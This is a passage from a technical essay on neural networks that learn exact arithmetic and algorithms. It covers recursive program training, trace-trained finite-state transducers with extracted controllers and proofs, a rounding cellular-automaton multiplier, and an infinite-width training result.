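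In the original version, the main program calls these two subprograms in turn until the digits run out, and the LSTM's state keeps changing throughout. A longer sum can therefore bring the LSTM into states it never reached in training. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) changed only the training records, so that the main program adds one column and then calls itself to do the rest. Every call resets the LSTM's state to zero, so its state at the start of each column doesn't depend on how many columns came before.

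Both versions learned addition from 200 sums of up to three digits and got every test sum right, up to 5,000 digits. Cai and colleagues also trained both versions on bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are out of order. The 100 training examples used lists of at most two numbers. The recursive version sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long, while the original sorted 6.7% of the lists of three numbers and no list of eight or more.

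The reset also makes a proof possible. In recursive addition, the LSTM runs only for the few steps needed to handle two neighbouring columns, so only a limited number of situations can arise, and a program can test them all. Cai and colleagues needed 20,181 test sums, which is consistent with a simple count. Two neighbouring columns can contain 100 × 100 combinations of digit pairs, each with or without a carry from the right, which makes 20,000 cases. The other 181 cases cover the last column of a sum. These are 81 digit pairs without a zero, each with or without a carry, and 19 one-digit sums that include a zero.

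The trained network got all 20,181 test cases right, so it adds numbers of any length correctly, provided both have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. Cai and colleagues say that a somewhat larger test set would remove these conditions. For quicksort, a single list of ten numbers covers every situation.

The proof is about the trained network itself, but it depends on a well-chosen program. An earlier version of quicksort worked just as well in practice but needed more subprograms and more readings from the scratch pad. Cai and colleagues changed it because they had trouble working out which situations could occur.

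### An agent that shows only its actions

For each task, Papazov and colleagues wrote an expert program that calculates on an unbounded grid. The training data are traces of what the expert reads, what it writes and how it moves at each step. They don't mark subprograms or include the expert's internal state. The researchers compare this to watching a teacher at a blackboard, where students see the chalk move but not what the teacher is thinking.

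The network that learns from these traces is a differentiable finite-state transducer, or DFST. Its state h is a list of d numbers. When the network reads the symbol xₜ, it computes

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

sₜ = B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

mₜ = C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

A, B and C each contain a separate table of weights for each symbol. The network writes the symbol with the highest score in s and makes the move with the highest score in m. It has no gates and no functions such as tanh.

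Such a network can imitate any finite controller. One number in h is 1 and the rest are 0, and the position of the 1 shows the current state. If reading a 1 in state 3 should lead to state 5, then column 3 of the table A[1] has a 1 in row 5 and 0 everywhere else. Many other sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so training doesn't have to find this one. Binary addition uses 4 symbols, 5 moves and 11 states, which gives 4 × 11 × (11 + 4 + 5) + 11 = 891 weights.

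### Adding 1 and 1

The expert for binary addition starts on the first symbol of 1+1 and takes 26 steps.

| Steps | What the expert does | Top row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Finds the plus sign, steps back and writes a marker below the last digit of the first number | 1 + 1 |
| 5–9 | Walks to the end of the second number and erases its last digit, a 1 | 1 + |
| 10–12 | Walks left along the lower row to the marker and moves up | 1 + |
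| 13–14 | Adds the 1, by changing 1 to 0 and writing a 1 in the empty cell to the left | 1 0 + |
| 15–17 | Goes back to the marker and moves it one place to the left | 1 0 + |
| 18–21 | Looks for another digit after the plus sign and finds none | 1 0 + |
| 22–26 | Erases the plus sign and the marker, then stops | 1 0 |

The answer is 10 in binary, or 2 in decimal. In steps 10 and 11, the expert reads a blank, leaves it blank and moves left. The trace would look the same at these steps if the erased digit had been 0. But at step 13, the expert writes 0 after erasing a 1 and would write 1 after erasing a 0. The network can write the correct digit only if its state has kept the erased one, and the trace contains no instruction to keep it.

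The expert adds the second number to a running total one digit at a time, so 111…1 + 111…1, one of the repeated-digit tests, involves a long carry for this agent. Adding the first digit carries through every place and turns the top row into 1000…0.

### Training and tests

The loss is the squared difference between the network's scores and the expert's actions, which are coded as 1 for the right choice and 0 for the others.

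| Task | Traces | Longest training numbers | Weights | Longest test numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |

For each task, some runs passed both the uniform and the robust test at the greatest length. In these tests the network receives the symbols the expert read and must predict each action. If every prediction matches, a network moving around the grid on its own would read the same symbols and take the same actions. Only rounding could make the results differ, because the tests multiply the tables in a different order.

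An ordinary recurrent network and a GRU also passed both binary tests after training on equally small sets of traces, so the results don't depend on the DFST's particular equations. A variant whose tables contain proportions that add up to one did well in binary but could not fit even small decimal training sets.

Papazov and colleagues also trained a DFST to imitate a universal interpreter, which reads the description of a Turing machine from the grid and runs that machine. The DFST has 4,335 weights and learned from 75 traces of five machines on inputs of at most five symbols. It then correctly simulated all ten test machines, five of which were not in the training data, on inputs of 500 symbols.

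### From a trained network to a finite controller

The proof that no algorithm can find a sufficient test length for every pair of such agents is by contradiction. Suppose one could. Take any program and build two agents that both run it for as many steps as their input has symbols. The agents finish with different actions if the program has stopped by then and with the same action otherwise, so they agree on every input only if the program never stops. Testing them up to the sufficient length would therefore show whether the program ever stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

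A proof therefore has to use the structure of a particular controller. A trained DFST has far too many possible states to inspect, since eleven 32-bit numbers can take on about 10¹⁰⁶ combinations of values. Papazov and colleagues reduce it to a small controller as follows:

1. Run the trained network on sample inputs and record its state at every step.
2. Link any two recorded states that are within a distance ε of each other, and treat each connected group as one state of the new controller.
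3. If the same group and symbol led to different actions, halve ε and start again.
4. If the same group and symbol led to several groups, merge those groups and repeat the check.
5. Merge any remaining states that behave identically.

| Task | States in the expert | States in the extracted controller | Sample runs | Controller unchanged from run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 100 | 4 |
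| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 100 | 42 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | 250 | 143 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | 2,000 | 1,870 |
| Universal interpreter | 15 | 44 | 100 | 23 |

The extracted controllers have more states than the experts, so the networks did not simply rediscover the experts' own states.

Extraction is simpler for the variant with proportions. Papazov and colleagues continue training with a penalty of 1 − Σp² on each column of proportions p, which is 0.18 for a column with 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for a column with a single 1. They increase the penalty's weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ over 5,000 updates, which pushes each column towards a single 1. The largest entry in each column then gives the next state or the action. This produced controllers for binary addition (17 states), binary multiplication (52 states) and the universal interpreter (28 states).

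### What the eight proofs cover

The two methods produced eight controllers, each with its own proof that it takes exactly the same actions as the expert. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them.

Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "carry a 1 left to the marker", and lists which states of the extracted controller belong to each phase. A program then checks that, for every possible reading in every phase, the expert and the extracted controller write the same symbol, make the same move and enter the same next phase. This takes 50 checks for the 22-state binary adder and 1,509 for decimal multiplication.

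The rest of the proof shows that the list of phases covers every possible run. For binary addition, it relies on the fact that after the expert has processed k digits of the second number, the top row contains the first number plus the value of those k digits, and the marker is k places to the left of where it started. In the example of 1+1, the top row contains 10 after one digit. Each round keeps this true, so it holds for numbers of any length.

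The arithmetic proofs cover all pairs of numbers, including pairs of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros. The proofs for the universal interpreter cover every Turing machine that uses the symbols 0 and 1, on every non-empty input.

### What remains an assumption

The proofs apply to the extracted controllers, which are ordinary finite programs. To extend the proofs to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need a further assumption. For the controllers found by grouping states, they assume that no further run, on any input, would change the controller. The evidence for this is stronger for the binary adder, which stayed the same from the fourth of 100 runs, than for the decimal multiplier, which was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000. For the variant with proportions, they assume that the network's state stays close enough to the ideal one at every step of every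 run.

Someone who only needs correct sums can use the extracted controller and ignore this gap. The proof by Cai and colleagues is stronger evidence that a network itself is exact, because their network's state is reset at each call, which leaves only finitely many situations to test. The DFST keeps its state throughout the run, for up to 50 million steps in the longest tests, so rounding errors could build up.

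### A multiplier trained on single steps

The 321-weight cellular automaton that Zichao Wei describes in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* avoids this kind of drift by rounding. If G is the grid, which starts out filled with the bit products, one step is

Gₜ₊₁ = round(Gₜ + f(Gₜ))

where f is a small convolutional network, and any negative result becomes 0. Every cell therefore contains a whole number after each step. For each cell with value v, the network also receives cos(πv), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. This makes the remainder after division by 2, which the carry rule needs, easy to compute.

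The network trained on single steps taken from random points in multiplications of 2- to 6-bit numbers, so it never had to learn from a long chain of its own steps. It predicted single steps perfectly after about 4,000 updates. In tests of up to 4,096 bits, it ran until the grid stopped changing. Each test above 16 bits used 50 random pairs.

It's easy to prove that the correct rule multiplies. If a 1 in row i and column j has the value 2^(i + j), the total value of the starting grid is the product of the two numbers. The total doesn't change when an entry moves one row down and one column towards column 0, or when a 2 in one row of column 0 is replaced with a 1 in the next row. When nothing more can move, column 0 contains the product in binary.

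A finite check could also show that the trained network follows this rule at every length. Under the correct rule, cells in column 0 never exceed 3, and all other cells contain 0 or 1. The network computes each cell's new value from a 3 × 3 block of cells, and fewer than 7,000 different blocks can occur, including those at the edges. If the network rounds to the right value on all of them, it multiplies correctly at every length. The published evidence is the random tests, which are more informative here than for a Neural GPU because one long multiplication uses the common blocks many times.

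Wei reports that five other networks learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it. Three were transformers. The other two were Mamba, a recurrent design that reads the grid as one long row, and a small network that processes each cell separately.

The claim about single steps can't be right for two of these networks, at least as the paper describes them. An empty cell must become 1 if the cell above and to the right of it contains a 1, and otherwise stay empty. A network that sees only one cell at a time can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a transformer without position marking, because it produces the same output for every empty cell in a grid. The comparison is therefore informative only for the other two transformers and Mamba. Wei's explanation for the transformers is that attention spreads its weight over all cells, so its proportions change as the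 grid grows.

### Exact addition from forty examples

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, proved a result about training that covers binary addition and multiplication, rearranging bits, and a one-instruction computer that can in principle run any program.

The network receives the current state of a calculation as a list of bits and produces the next state. A loop rounds the output and feeds it back in. Each training example shows one small part of a step. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, four for each position. Three cover the bit pairs 01, 10 and 11, and the fourth covers passing a carry to the next position. Networks trained on these examples can add all 4¹⁰ pairs of 10-bit numbers, more than a million.

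The proof uses the theory of infinitely wide two-layer networks, which gives the average output of such a network after training. For each output bit, that average is

w₁ × (matching examples with this bit set) + w₀ × (other examples with this bit set)

An example matches if its part of the input is present in the current state. The weight w₁ is positive, and w₀ is zero or negative. If the right answer is 0, no matching example has the bit set, so the output is not positive. If the right answer is 1, exactly one matching example has the bit set, and the output is positive as long as fewer than −w₁/w₀ other examples also have it set. For addition, that limit is 4, and at most one other example has the bit set.

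The output of a single trained network varies around this average, so Back de Luca and colleagues average the outputs of many networks before rounding. The number of networks needed to get every input right with high probability grows with the square of the number of bits.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The networks are infinitely wide, the designer supplies each small instruction separately, and the encoding ensures that no two training examples overlap. The result is exact for every pair of numbers of a given length, but longer numbers need a larger input and new training, so it involves no length generalisation. Back de Luca and colleagues tested the theory on real networks only for rearranging bits, using 50,000 hidden units in each network. For addition and multiplication, they calculated what infinitely wide networks would do on average.

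### What is left for the network to learn

The main objection to step supervision is that someone who can supply the steps already has the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues, for example, produced 25 traces of binary addition by first writing an 11-state program that adds perfectly, and that program is a better choice than the network for anyone who only wants sums.

The importance of this objection depends on how much of the algorithm the training data specify. Wei's training program computes the correct next grid for every example, so the network learns to copy a function that already exists as code. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter's records specify the structure of the program, and the network learns which call to make in each situation. The network still has to generalise to some extent, because 200 training sums can't include all the situations in the 20,181 test sums.

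The grid agent has to learn the most on its own, because the traces don't show what it should remember. In most runs, Papazov and colleagues gave it a hint by setting the length of its state to the expert's number of states. The hint wasn't essential for binary addition, where agents with states of 8, 14 and 17 numbers also reached the 5,000-digit limit, though an agent with a state of 5 numbers did not. Training of this kind might therefore be useful when people can watch a procedure but can't read its rules, for example when the source code of an old program is lost. None of these experiments tests such a case, because the researchers wrote every expert themselves.

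Papazov and colleagues justify training on steps partly by Gold's theorem, but that theorem doesn't rule out learning arithmetic from answers alone. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proved that answers are enough for functions computable in polynomial time, which include addition and multiplication. Suppose a learner lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and always guesses the first pair that gives every known answer within its limit. Each wrong pair before the first right one eventually fails on some example, so the guess changes only finitely many times.

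They also proved that the answers and a rough upper limit on the number of steps for each input are enough to learn any computable function. A Neural GPU gets similar help, because its designers fix the number of steps. But full traces don't make learning easy in general. Papazov and Flammarion showed that no method can learn every grid agent from a number of traces that grows only polynomially with the size of the agent. The case for step supervision in arithmetic is therefore practical, because the steps make it much easier for gradient descent to find a good rule from little data.

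The grid agent needs less data than the Neural GPU, but how much less depends on whether one counts examples or training targets. The agent used 25 traces for binary addition and 100 for binary multiplication, while the Neural GPU used 200,000 examples per task, which is 8,000 and 2,000 times as many. But each step of a trace gives the network two targets, a symbol and a move. In the 2025 version by Papazov and colleagues, the longest traces had 70 steps for addition and 464 for multiplication. If the later traces are no longer than that, the agent trained on at most 3,500 targets for addition and 92,800 for multiplication. The Neural GPU's examples contain about 4.4 million answer symbols per task, so with these maximums the ratios fall to about 1,250 and 47.

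The two systems also solve different problems, because the Neural GPU has to find its own method, while the agent learns one that someone else designed. The agent's method takes far more steps in sequence. But the agent learned decimal multiplication directly, without the sequence of easier bases that Price and colleagues used, and the proofs for its extracted controllers cover every carry chain. No one has extracted a finite rule from a trained Neural GPU and proved it correct.
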